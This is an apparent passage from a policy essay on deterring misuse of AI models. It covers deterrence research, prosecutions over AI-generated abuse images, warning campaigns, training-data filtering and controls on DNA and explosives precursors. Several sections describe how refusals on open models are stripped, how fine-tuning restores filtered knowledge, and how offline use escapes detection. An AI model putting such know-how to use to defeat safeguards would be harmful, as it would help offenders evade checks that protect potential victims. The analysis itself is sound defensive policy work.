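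As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, one in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. Then 100 people want to, and if desire and skill are unrelated, the expected number who also have the skill is 0.01. If an AI model lets one adult in 100 do the work, the expected number rises to 1. This assumes that they lack only skill, but a lack of materials, equipment or nerve may still stop them.

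A trained scientist who considers an attack has a career to lose and works among colleagues who might notice. If AI spreads the skill, a larger share of the people capable of an attack will have no such career or colleagues. There will then be more capable people, and they will be harder to deter on average.

Skill and malice have sometimes coincided. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American army scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Three-quarters of the lone offenders the FBI studied had at least some college education, but that is far less than the expertise Amodei has in mind, and *The Base Rate Study* found university experience more common in the general population than among lone-actor terrorists. Cases like Kaczynski and Ivins are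 too few to refute the claim that skill and malice rarely coincide.

Fishman objects that Amodei's focus on mass violence understates more ordinary dangers. Terrorists often limit their violence because attacking a well-chosen target can have a large political effect. Open models that run on simple devices could help them attack such targets from a distance, and could help people with no engineering skill become builders. Most would-be attackers don't want to kill thousands, so on this view the larger change may come from people who want to kill a few. Fishman expects such attacks within a few years. Fishman co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and Amodei's company sells closed models, so both have a commercial interest in how governments respond.

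Fishman's attacker and Amodei's need very different help from a model. Zhang's taxonomy lets developers describe such differences before they decide whether to release an open-weight model. They rate a possible misuser on six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. One sample profile is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for months with under $1,000. Another is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, at least $50,000 and about a week. The researcher mainly needs help with planning, while the criminals need information about their target, so a test designed for one could miss the danger from the other.

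None of the six attributes covers motive. They describe what affects *p* and *C*, which suits Zhang's purpose of testing a model's capabilities, but they leave out *B*, *E* and *S*. Two graduate researchers with identical ratings could respond differently to the same threat if one hopes to keep a career and the other expects to die. A profile for deterrence would also have to record whether the person expects to survive, wants an audience and has anyone to lose. Even the existing six would be an improvement for some companies, because Zhang found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published little about which misusers they are trying to guard against.

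## Does the threat of punishment reach people who run models privately?

Most people who would misuse AI for money or sexual gratification don't want to go to prison. Whether the threat of prison deters them depends on how likely they think they are to be caught, and a model running on a private computer leaves police very little evidence.

### Certainty and severity

In the decision rule, doubling the perceived chance of punishment (*q*) deters as much as doubling the loss it brings (*S*), but real offenders seem more sensitive to *q*. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), based on a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, ranks the chance of being caught well above the punishment itself as a deterrent. Even very harsh penalties do little to deter criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught.

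In a later review, *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows the claim, arguing that the chance of arrest deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment especially convincing.

| Setting | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid court fines | offenders faced imminent jail, often briefly, if they didn't pay | many more paid |
| California | a third serious offence brought 25 years or more | about 20% fewer arrests among people with two "strikes" |
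| Richmond, Virginia | gun crimes brought much longer federal sentences | no apparent effect |
| Florida | offenders turned 18 and moved to adult courts | a tiny fall in offending, not statistically significant |
| Survey of young American men | at adulthood, their perceived chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points | no convincing effect on the crimes they reported |

The young men in the survey expected jail more often but didn't clearly offend less. This is weaker evidence against the idea that certainty matters than it seems, because turning 18 changes how courts treat a car thief without making police more likely to catch one.

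Nagin concludes that a short, nearly certain jail term can change behaviour, but adding years to an already long sentence has little or no effect. California's law deterred some people, but the cost of imprisoning people for decades probably far exceeded the value of the crimes it prevented.

One reason may be that much of the loss comes with the arrest. Friends and relatives find out, and the person may lose a job, whatever the court later decides. Suppose $60,000 of the fraudster's $100,000 loss comes from the arrest and criminal record, and $40,000 from time in prison. (The split is invented, like the rest of that example.) Doubling the prison term raises *S* to at most $140,000. With *q* at 2%, the expected loss is $1,000 + 0.02 × $140,000 = $3,800, well below the expected gain of $6,000. The loss from prison would have to be almost five times as large to deter the fraudster, whereas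 raising *q* from 2% to just over 5% would be enough on its own.

Perceptions of punishment matter as much for individuals as they do for states. Apel (2022) reviewed the research in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* and found that people know roughly what the law allows and notice changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. Perceived risk is less closely linked to behaviour in emotionally or socially charged situations. People also revise their estimates of risk based on their own and other people's experience.

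That last finding is discouraging for efforts to deter private misuse of a model. Suppose a person's initial belief carries the same weight as having seen one arrest in 20 offences, a 5% risk. If they then commit 100 more offences at home without being arrested, their estimate falls to one in 120, or less than 1%. Each undetected offence lowers the perceived risk a little, and someone with an offline model can commit many in an afternoon.

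### Where the chance of capture comes from

Nagin treats the chance of punishment as a series of chances, each depending on the one before. For a person misusing a model, a simple version is:

*q* = (chance that someone notices) × (chance that police then identify the person) × (chance of punishment once they do)

If, to use invented figures, 1% of offences come to police notice, police identify the offender in 50% of those cases, and 80% of identified offenders are punished, then *q*, the chance that an offence is punished, is 0.4%. Identifying the offender in every case that came to notice would raise *q* only to 0.8%. If 10% of offences came to notice and the other figures stayed the same, *q* would be 4%. Longer sentences would not change the chances of notice, identification or punishment.

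A closed provider's logs and automatic monitoring make it more likely that someone will notice misuse. Someone who runs a downloaded open model offline avoids both, so police have to wait until that person does something that other people or companies can see. Most crimes eventually require such an act. A fraudster has to contact victims and collect their money, and someone planning an attack usually has to buy materials and often tells people about it.

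Someone who makes illegal sexual images for private use can commit the crime alone, but the risk of arrest grows quickly once they start sharing. If each exchange has an independent 1% chance of leading to an arrest, the chance of at least one arrest over 50 exchanges is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

### United States v. Anderegg

The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, shows how a private user can be detected and what American law can punish. According to the government's account in the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), he installed Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator, on a personal laptop, added software to it and made hundreds of sexual images of young children. The Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* puts the number in the thousands.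 The government concedes that none of the images behind the charges depicts a real child.

Nobody appears to have noticed the images while they stayed on the laptop. In October 2023 Meta reported to the American clearing house for such material that an Instagram user had sent some of them to a minor's account in a direct message. In the same conversation the user had explained how to make them with Stable Diffusion. Police linked the account to Anderegg, searched the house and seized the devices.

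A grand jury indicted Anderegg on four counts: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring obscene material to a child under 16, and possessing at least one such image. Together the counts carried a minimum of five years in prison and a maximum of 70. The trial judge dismissed only the possession count, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal.

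Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion, which rests on earlier Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish possession of sexual images of real children, because the aim was to protect the children rather than to control the owner's thoughts. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that appeared to show minors, because no child had suffered in making them.

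Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers only obscene images but doesn't require that the child exist. Prosecutors used this law against Anderegg. The appeals court decided that obscene images of invented children at home are more like the films in *Stanley* than the photographs in *Osborne*.

The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and because he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. If the government had won on this point, downloading an open model might have been enough to lose *Stanley*'s protection for anything generated with it at home.

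The government also argued that offenders could use the images to groom children, that viewing them could make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that police could no longer tell real images from generated ones. The Supreme Court had rejected versions of all four arguments in 2002. The appeals judges said they had misgivings about applying a decision from before modern image generators, but that only the Supreme Court could change it.

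### What the ruling leaves in place

The ruling concerns only one count, so the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images to a minor still stand, though Anderegg hasn't been convicted of any of them. The production charge matters most for people who never share anything, because it covers making images on a private laptop. The appeals court wasn't asked whether the Constitution allows that charge when the images never leave the house. For now, someone in Wisconsin may have a right to keep such an image at home and still face prosecution for making it.

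The ruling doesn't protect images of real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court also distinguished wholly generated pictures from "morphed" ones, which are made by altering innocent photographs of real children. It noted that morphed pictures involve the interests of real children, and it left the ban on them in place. Many offenders who use AI start from innocent photographs of real children.

It also doesn't settle the law elsewhere in the United States. In February 2026, a federal court in Ohio rejected the same kind of constitutional challenge, and a jury then convicted the defendant, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the rules. Judge Lee, who wrote the Anderegg opinion, also asked for guidance in a separate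 opinion that one colleague joined. Lee noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for generated images increases demand for real ones to train on, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all. The government hadn't made that argument.

The ruling probably affects deterrence little for people who share images and more for people who don't. The threat of punishment for mere possession was already weak, because police rarely find out who has the images. The ruling may weaken it further by making searches harder to justify when police only have evidence that someone keeps generated images at home. Some people may also remember only the headline and wrongly conclude that making the images is legal.

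### Sentences in 2026

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that Strahler was sentenced to 15 years on 8 September 2026. The sentence also covers cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, so it doesn't show how long a sentence the new offence would bring by itself.

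Strahler had sent AI-generated sexual images of women to the women themselves, their relatives and their co-workers. This kind of harassment is easy to detect because the victim has to know about it, and these victims went to the police. According to Cole, Strahler resumed the harassment after a first arrest and release in early 2025, and more women came forward after a second. He can hardly have thought arrest unlikely when he had just been arrested. His conduct looks like the emotionally charged behaviour that Apel found to be less affected by perceived risk.

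The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* says Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 "AI web-based models" on a phone. It doesn't name them or say which were open. The word "web-based" suggests companies ran at least some of them.

Other cases reached the police in similar ways. The Justice Department's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* describes a man who contacted the police to report an airman's sexual interest in children. Officers then searched the man's phone and found messages in which he claimed he could make virtual-reality abuse material from photographs of real children. The Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2026) traces an Ohio case to reports about files shared on Kik, a messaging app.

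In Utah, a woman complained that a man had explicit photographs of her without her consent. The Justice Department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) reports that police found about 20 altered photographs of children on his phone. In Missouri, a coffee shop customer noticed another customer trying to make abuse images with AI and reported it, according to the Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026).

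| Case | What alerted the police | AI tool, as reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (Anderegg) | Meta reported images sent to a minor | Stable Diffusion, on a laptop | three charges remain |
| Columbus, Ohio (Strahler) | victims complained | many platforms and "web-based models", unnamed | 15 years |
| Hilliard, Ohio | reports of files shared on Kik | "AI programs", unnamed | 14 years |
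| Anchorage, Alaska | the offender reported someone else | unnamed | 5.8 years |
| Washington County, Utah | a victim complained | unnamed | 5 years |
| Springfield, Missouri | a stranger saw the screen | an image-generation website | convicted in June |

Only the Anderegg case clearly involves an open model on a private computer. In all six cases, police found the AI images on a device only after receiving a report or complaint, which in Anchorage came from the offender himself. The table can't show how often offenders are caught, because it includes only those who were.

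The judge in Anchorage cited general deterrence, meaning the effect of a sentence on other people, and press releases are one way to produce it. But a reader who already makes such images may instead conclude from that case that they shouldn't invite the police to look at their phone. The Utah man's offence began shortly after he finished probation for voyeurism, so at least one previous conviction had not been enough to deter him.

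### Proposals to raise penalties

These sentences are already long, and Nagin found that lengthening long sentences brings the least benefit. American lawmakers and commentators have nevertheless proposed heavier penalties for crimes committed with AI.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* in the U.S. Congress in November 2025. Its stated reasons include a July 2025 incident in which callers used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice when contacting three foreign ministers. For crimes committed with the help of AI, the bill would set maximum penalties of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for mail or wire fraud, and 30 years and $2 million for bank fraud.

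The bill would barely change maximum prison sentences. Federal law already allows up to 20 years for ordinary mail and wire fraud and 30 years for bank fraud, whether or not the fraudster used AI. The bill would mostly raise fines, which would do little to deter a fraudster who couldn't pay the old ones. It would also require prosecutors to prove that the fraudster used AI. They could ask the provider of a closed model for records, but for a private copy they would usually need the fraudster's own computer, and they would already have made an arrest by the time they got it.

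A larger increase in *S* could deter some fraudsters who are almost deterred already, but only if they knew about it. People who don't expect to be identified have no reason to look up the penalty.

Fishman's proposal has a better chance of affecting behaviour. Fishman would treat deliberate fine-tuning for violence as premeditation, and wants Congress to state that doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organisation counts as material support. Using a model to choose victims by a protected characteristic, such as race, could bring hate crime charges and a longer sentence. Fishman would not extend liability to the developers of the original models.

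Treating fine-tuning as premeditation would mainly increase the penalty after an attack. A material support charge could come earlier, because the crime would be complete once someone altered the model for the organisation, even if no attack followed. The charge would give police grounds to arrest a member of a small group who adapts a model and passes it to the others, and would give that member a reason to refuse.

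Detection is again difficult, because someone can fine-tune a small model on one computer without changing anything outside it. The material support rule would not cover a lone actor with no ties to a designated organisation. Purpose is also hard to prove, since a game developer or a researcher might do the same training. The law would work best where people share the altered model or discuss it, because then there are witnesses and messages.

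### Warning people before they offend

Police can also try to raise *q* directly by telling people that they may be caught. The best-studied attempts concern denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or game server with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month, often to teenagers and gamers with little technical skill. Like casual misusers of AI, the buyers are numerous and hard to identify, and each is a minor offender.

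In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of attack data to measure the effects of police action. They ran decoy servers that looked useful to attackers and recorded the traffic sent through them. Using a regression designed for uneven weekly counts, they compared the number of attacks after each police action with the number predicted from earlier trends.

Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The advertisements explained that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks in the United States continued to rise. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases. The advertisements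 reached people as they were considering a purchase, whereas few teenagers looking for a booter read about court cases.

Nobody assigned countries to the campaign at random, so something else could have slowed British attacks during those six months. One campaign also doesn't show how long an effect would last if the advertisements kept running and people got used to them.

Police have also seized booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the FBI's seizure of 15 booters in December 2018, using traffic records from internet providers and attacks the researchers bought against their own equipment. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one booter soon returned under a new address. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022, in which police seized dozens of sites in two waves and set up fake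 booters. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but they attracted 80–90% fewer visitors.

| Measure | People it reached | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised court cases | anyone following the news | no consistent change | none |
| A hacking forum closed its booter section, 2016 | buyers and sellers on the forum | fewer attacks worldwide | about 13 weeks |
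| British search advertisements, 2017–18 | young people searching for booters | growth stopped in Britain | while they ran, about six months |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | customers and operators | down by about a third | at least 10 weeks |
| International seizures, from December 2022 | customers and operators | down 20–40% after the first wave, little after the second | about six weeks at most |

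Seizing a site frightens customers and also takes away the service they were using. The drop in attacks therefore reflects both deterrence and disruption, so the advertisements are better evidence about fear of the law. In online chats after the seizures, Vu and colleagues did find users who felt less safe and operators who decided to quit.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) concludes that police probably can't eliminate booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, but can keep suppressing them. By its standard, police would succeed if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of an easy tool for teenagers. A similar outcome for AI misuse would mean fewer casual offenders, but those who remained would be more skilled and harder to deter.

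### Warnings to intruders and to people seeking abuse images

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) ran randomised experiments on people who had already broken the law. They connected computers to the internet solely to let hackers in, and chose at random which ones would display a warning to anyone who broke in. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

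The warning made intrusions significantly shorter, but it didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of break-ins. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders carry on but limit what they do. The warning shortened repeat intrusions less on computers with fast connections, which are more valuable to a hacker. The experiment doesn't show whether the warning made anyone give up hacking, and some of the intruders may have been automated programs that couldn't read it.

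Research on abuse images has tested people at an earlier stage. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access “Barely Legal” Pornography*, built a fake website that claimed to offer legal pornography with performers who had just turned 18. The 419 people who tried to visit didn't know they were in an experiment. Almost three-quarters of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with about half of those warned that police could trace their connection or that the material might be illegal. Warnings about harm to victims or viewers worked less well. The study shows that a warning can stop a curious visitor, but it measured only one click by people seeking legal material, so it doesn't show how warnings affect committed offenders.

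Larger trials on real websites lack such a clean comparison. Google and Microsoft began blocking searches for child abuse material and showing warnings in 2013. Steel (2015), in *Web-Based Child Pornography*, found that such searches fell by 67% in a year, with no similar drop on Yandex, a Russian search engine that hadn't taken the same steps. The blocking, rather than the warnings, may account for much of the fall. In Britain, Pornhub showed people who searched for abuse material a warning and a chatbot offering confidential help. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, reported that the warning appeared 4.4 million times in about 18 months, and that in 82% of the sessions that triggered it once, the user didn't search for such material again. Some of those users may have gone to another site.

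### Reaching people who run models offline

These warnings all reached offenders through systems that other people controlled, namely search engines, websites and computers run by researchers. Running a model offline involves no such system. Software for running models could display warnings, but the user could switch them off as easily as the model's refusals.

Before running a model offline, most people search for it, download it from a site and look for instructions, and some rent a server. A person who searches for a program that undresses people in photographs could see an advertisement explaining that making such images of a child is a serious crime. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people see the advertisement, 2,000 of them would otherwise offend, and it stops one in ten of those 2,000. That is 200 fewer offenders, without police having to identify any of the 2,000. The other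 98,000 lose a few seconds, a much smaller imposition than an investigation. The advertisement wouldn't reach someone who already has the model on a laptop.

The warning also has to be true. A claim that police can see what people do with a downloaded model would be false, and users would learn that from experience. Police could truthfully say that they catch people who send, sell, boast about or buy such material, as they did in the cases above. That warning is likely to discourage sharing more than making. Reducing sharing is still worthwhile for altered photographs of real children, because circulation adds to the harm and gives other offenders material to copy. But the same warning could do damage if it discouraged people planning violence from revealing their intentions, since that can expose an attack.

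## Can misuse be made too difficult to be worth trying?

Obstacles can stop people whom warnings and the police don't reach. An attempt fails if the model never learned the dangerous facts, the supplier refuses the order, or the target has already fixed the flaw. People who expect to fail may also decide not to try.

### Blocking attempts and discouraging them

An obstacle makes some attempts fail, whether or not the attackers knew about it. It also leads some people not to try, and only this second effect is deterrence by denial.

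As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack and 30 succeed. A new obstacle then halves the success rate. If everyone still tries, 15 succeed. If half also give up, 50 people try and seven or eight succeed. The obstacle halves the harm by blocking attacks, then halves it again by deterring people from trying. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where prevention reduces harm both directly and by lowering the attacker's investment, and the two effects are equal. One would expect them to be equal if attackers cut their effort in proportion to the expected prize.

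Real attackers may not drop out so evenly. In the earlier worked example, the fraudster stopped completely once the chance of success fell below 15%. If most attackers have similar thresholds, one obstacle may deter nobody while a slightly larger one deters nearly everybody.

AI increases the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled each one's attempts, there would be six times as many attempts, and defenders would have to cut the success rate to a sixth to keep the number of successful attacks level. In most of the paper's scenarios, the number of attempts rises, partly because AI encourages people who would not otherwise have tried.

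### What attackers know about an obstacle

A hidden obstacle can block an attack, but an obstacle can deter only attackers who know about it. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), a game theory study, compares a defender who protects facilities first, in view of the attacker, with one who acts at the same time as the attacker. It finds that over one range of conditions, the defender spends the same in both cases, but protecting first completely deters an attacker who would otherwise sometimes attack. Where the attacker would otherwise always attack, protecting first also deters, but the defender has to spend more on each vulnerable facility.

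Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe about the defences. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026) assumes that each attacker turns back if the chance of capture appears to exceed a threshold. Two attackers facing the same defences can therefore behave differently if they have heard different things about them.

Defenders sometimes bluff, for example with dummy cameras, but bluffing is much harder with a downloaded model. A burglar who tests an alarm risks arrest, while a home user can ask a model the same question a hundred times in private. Users who can judge the answers will soon learn roughly what the model can do.

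Novices often can't judge a model's answers, so they may still act on confident but mistaken advice. A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model therefore has a reason to publicise the removal.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers add most safeguards to open models after the main training. They teach the model to refuse certain requests or try to make it forget certain facts, but the underlying knowledge tends to survive, and a little further training brings it back. Developers can instead filter the training text so that the model never learns the material.

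*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The aim was to filter a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons out of the training text. A search for listed terms first cleared more than 90% of documents without further review. A small AI classifier then read the flagged documents and decided which to discard. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

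The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to answer without a list of options, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the best alternative safeguards.

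Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who already has that information may gain little from the model. They found that a second safeguard helped against this, but no combination they tested withstood every attack. Their models were also small and weak for their size, and multiple-choice questions about a stand-in subject can't show whether a filtered model would still help someone in a laboratory.

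Filtering also seems better at removing facts than at changing behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to prompt into writing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact.

Filtering training data may work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for harmful knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model learned medicine as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. With whole documents removed, the difference was only about 30 times. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam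 questions and normally on other subjects. The effect grew with every increase in model size, but the largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many.

### How long filtering lasts

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied specialised biological models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks, and again the effect was larger in larger models. But further training on the missing proteins restored most of the lost ability at modest cost. They judge that a person with suitable data and the necessary skills could also afford to reverse the safeguard in *Deep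 Ignorance*.

The two findings are compatible. Filtering lasts much longer than earlier safeguards, but the computing needed to undo it isn't expensive. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle, because the harmless test material and questions they used cost over $200,000 to assemble, and dangerous material would require more expertise. Someone with that expertise would also have less need of the model.

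In the decision rule, filtering mostly raises *C*, the cost of trying, for people who could repair the model, and lowers *p*, the chance of success, for those who couldn't. This helps deter novices, provided nobody else repairs the model for them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. So one person can remove a safeguard for everyone, whereas each fraudster has to get past a bank's checks separately.

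Many people are willing to remove refusals from open models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of altered models without refusals on Hugging Face. Probably fewer people want to restore knowledge about biological weapons, and even fewer have the skill to do it and would publish the result. If so, filtering training data protects best in subjects that attract few skilled enthusiasts.

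There is still little evidence from real releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI used some of these techniques in its open gpt-oss models and found that deliberately harmful fine-tuning didn't bring them to its high-risk threshold. But the report considers the effect of such safeguards against real attackers uncertain. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai, rank filtering among the most durable defences but still recommend combining it with others.

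### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot used filtering on one of the strongest open models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and practice exercises but kept its general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want an open model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

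*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who can choose among many targets will hardly notice the difference between success rates of 90.5% and 81%, so the filtering probably deterred very few people by itself.

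Filtering did achieve Moonshot's narrower aim of not giving attackers a better open tool than they already had. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test by almost five percentage points, but the released version doesn't beat it. This benefit lasts only until another developer publishes a better open tool.

The weak result may be due to the subject, since much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A stricter filter might have lowered the score further while making the model somewhat worse at coding and less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including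 older systems that get little attention.

### Controls on materials

Someone planning a biological attack or a bombing needs materials as well as advice. Suppliers can refuse to sell those materials regardless of which model the person used or whether they altered it.

Petropoulos and colleagues identify DNA synthesis as a choke point that needs stricter oversight. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Tse and colleagues list compulsory sequence checks among the measures that make a society more resilient, and argue that a more resilient society can safely tolerate more capable open models.

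Much of this screening began as a voluntary commitment by companies. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen, but the framework did not cover other buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes biosecurity checks.

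Early evidence suggested that compliance with screening was poor. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the test doesn't show how the same companies screen in 2026. But screening that fails that often does little to deter a well-informed attacker.

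The EU has more binding rules on explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Since February 2021, Regulation 2019/1148 has barred members of the public from buying the most dangerous precursors above set concentrations, unless their country offers licences and has granted them one. Sellers must check the licence. When they sell restricted chemicals to a business, they must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

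The duty to report makes these controls a form of punishment as well as denial, because a customer who might otherwise respond to a refusal by going elsewhere may get a visit from the police. If a plan needs three purchases and each has an independent 20% chance of prompting a report (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

The checks depend on shops knowing the rules and on sellers recognising a suspicious customer among many farmers, cleaners and hobbyists. They do nothing to stop attacks with knives or vehicles. An accomplice can also supply the chemicals, as prosecutors allege happened in the Palm Springs case, so the checks may have to stop someone other than the attacker.

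### Repairing software faster

Hackers don't need restricted materials, so denial against them has to work mainly at the target. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a race between an attacker and a defender to find the same software flaw. The attacker decides how much to search after the defender has invested in finding and repairing flaws. The attacker gives up completely once

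*defender's finding rate × repair rate ≥ value of access × attacker's search productivity ÷ cost of searching*

In an example with invented figures, access is worth $1,000 a day to the attacker until the defender repairs the flaw. Each $50 the attacker spends on searching adds 0.001 to the daily chance of finding the flaw. The right-hand side is therefore 1,000 × 0.001 ÷ 50 = 0.02. If the defender takes an average of 100 days to find the flaw and 10 to repair it, the left-hand side is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is far too low. The results below assume that the attacker's gain is the value of access multiplied by its expected duration.

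| Defender's speed | Attacker spends | Chance attacker finds it first | Expected days of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds in 100 days, repairs in 10 | $1,736 | 78% | 7.8 |
| finds in 20 days, repairs in 10 | $2,500 | 50% | 5.0 |
| finds in 100 days, repairs in 1, attacker doesn't react | $1,736 | 78% | 0.78 |
| finds in 100 days, repairs in 1, attacker reacts | $207 | 29% | 0.29 |
| finds in 50 days, repairs in 1 | nothing | 0% | 0 |

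Cutting the repair time from ten days to one directly reduces the expected days of access from 7.8 to 0.78 if the attacker searches as hard as before. Deterrence reduces the figure further, to 0.29, because the attacker searches less when access is worth less.

The example also shows that better defense can make an attacker spend more. When the defender finds flaws in 20 days instead of 100, the attacker spends $2,500 instead of $1,736 to stay in the race, though the attacker's chance of winning still falls. Attacker spending can also rise in a different model, in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). In one case, a system starts with a 75% chance of a breach, and the attacker spends most when the defender has reduced that chance to about 24%. The attacker stops once the chance falls below a lower threshold. The paper calls the defender's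 cost of reaching that threshold the "price of deterrence". Defenders who judge their progress by the number of attacks could therefore conclude that their spending has failed when it has begun to work.

### Whether defence kept ahead in 2026

AI can change every term in the inequality. If it makes attackers and defenders find flaws twice as fast, both sides of the inequality double and the outcome still depends on repair speed. If it also halves the attacker's cost of searching, an attacker who was barely deterred before will start again unless the defender becomes twice as fast.

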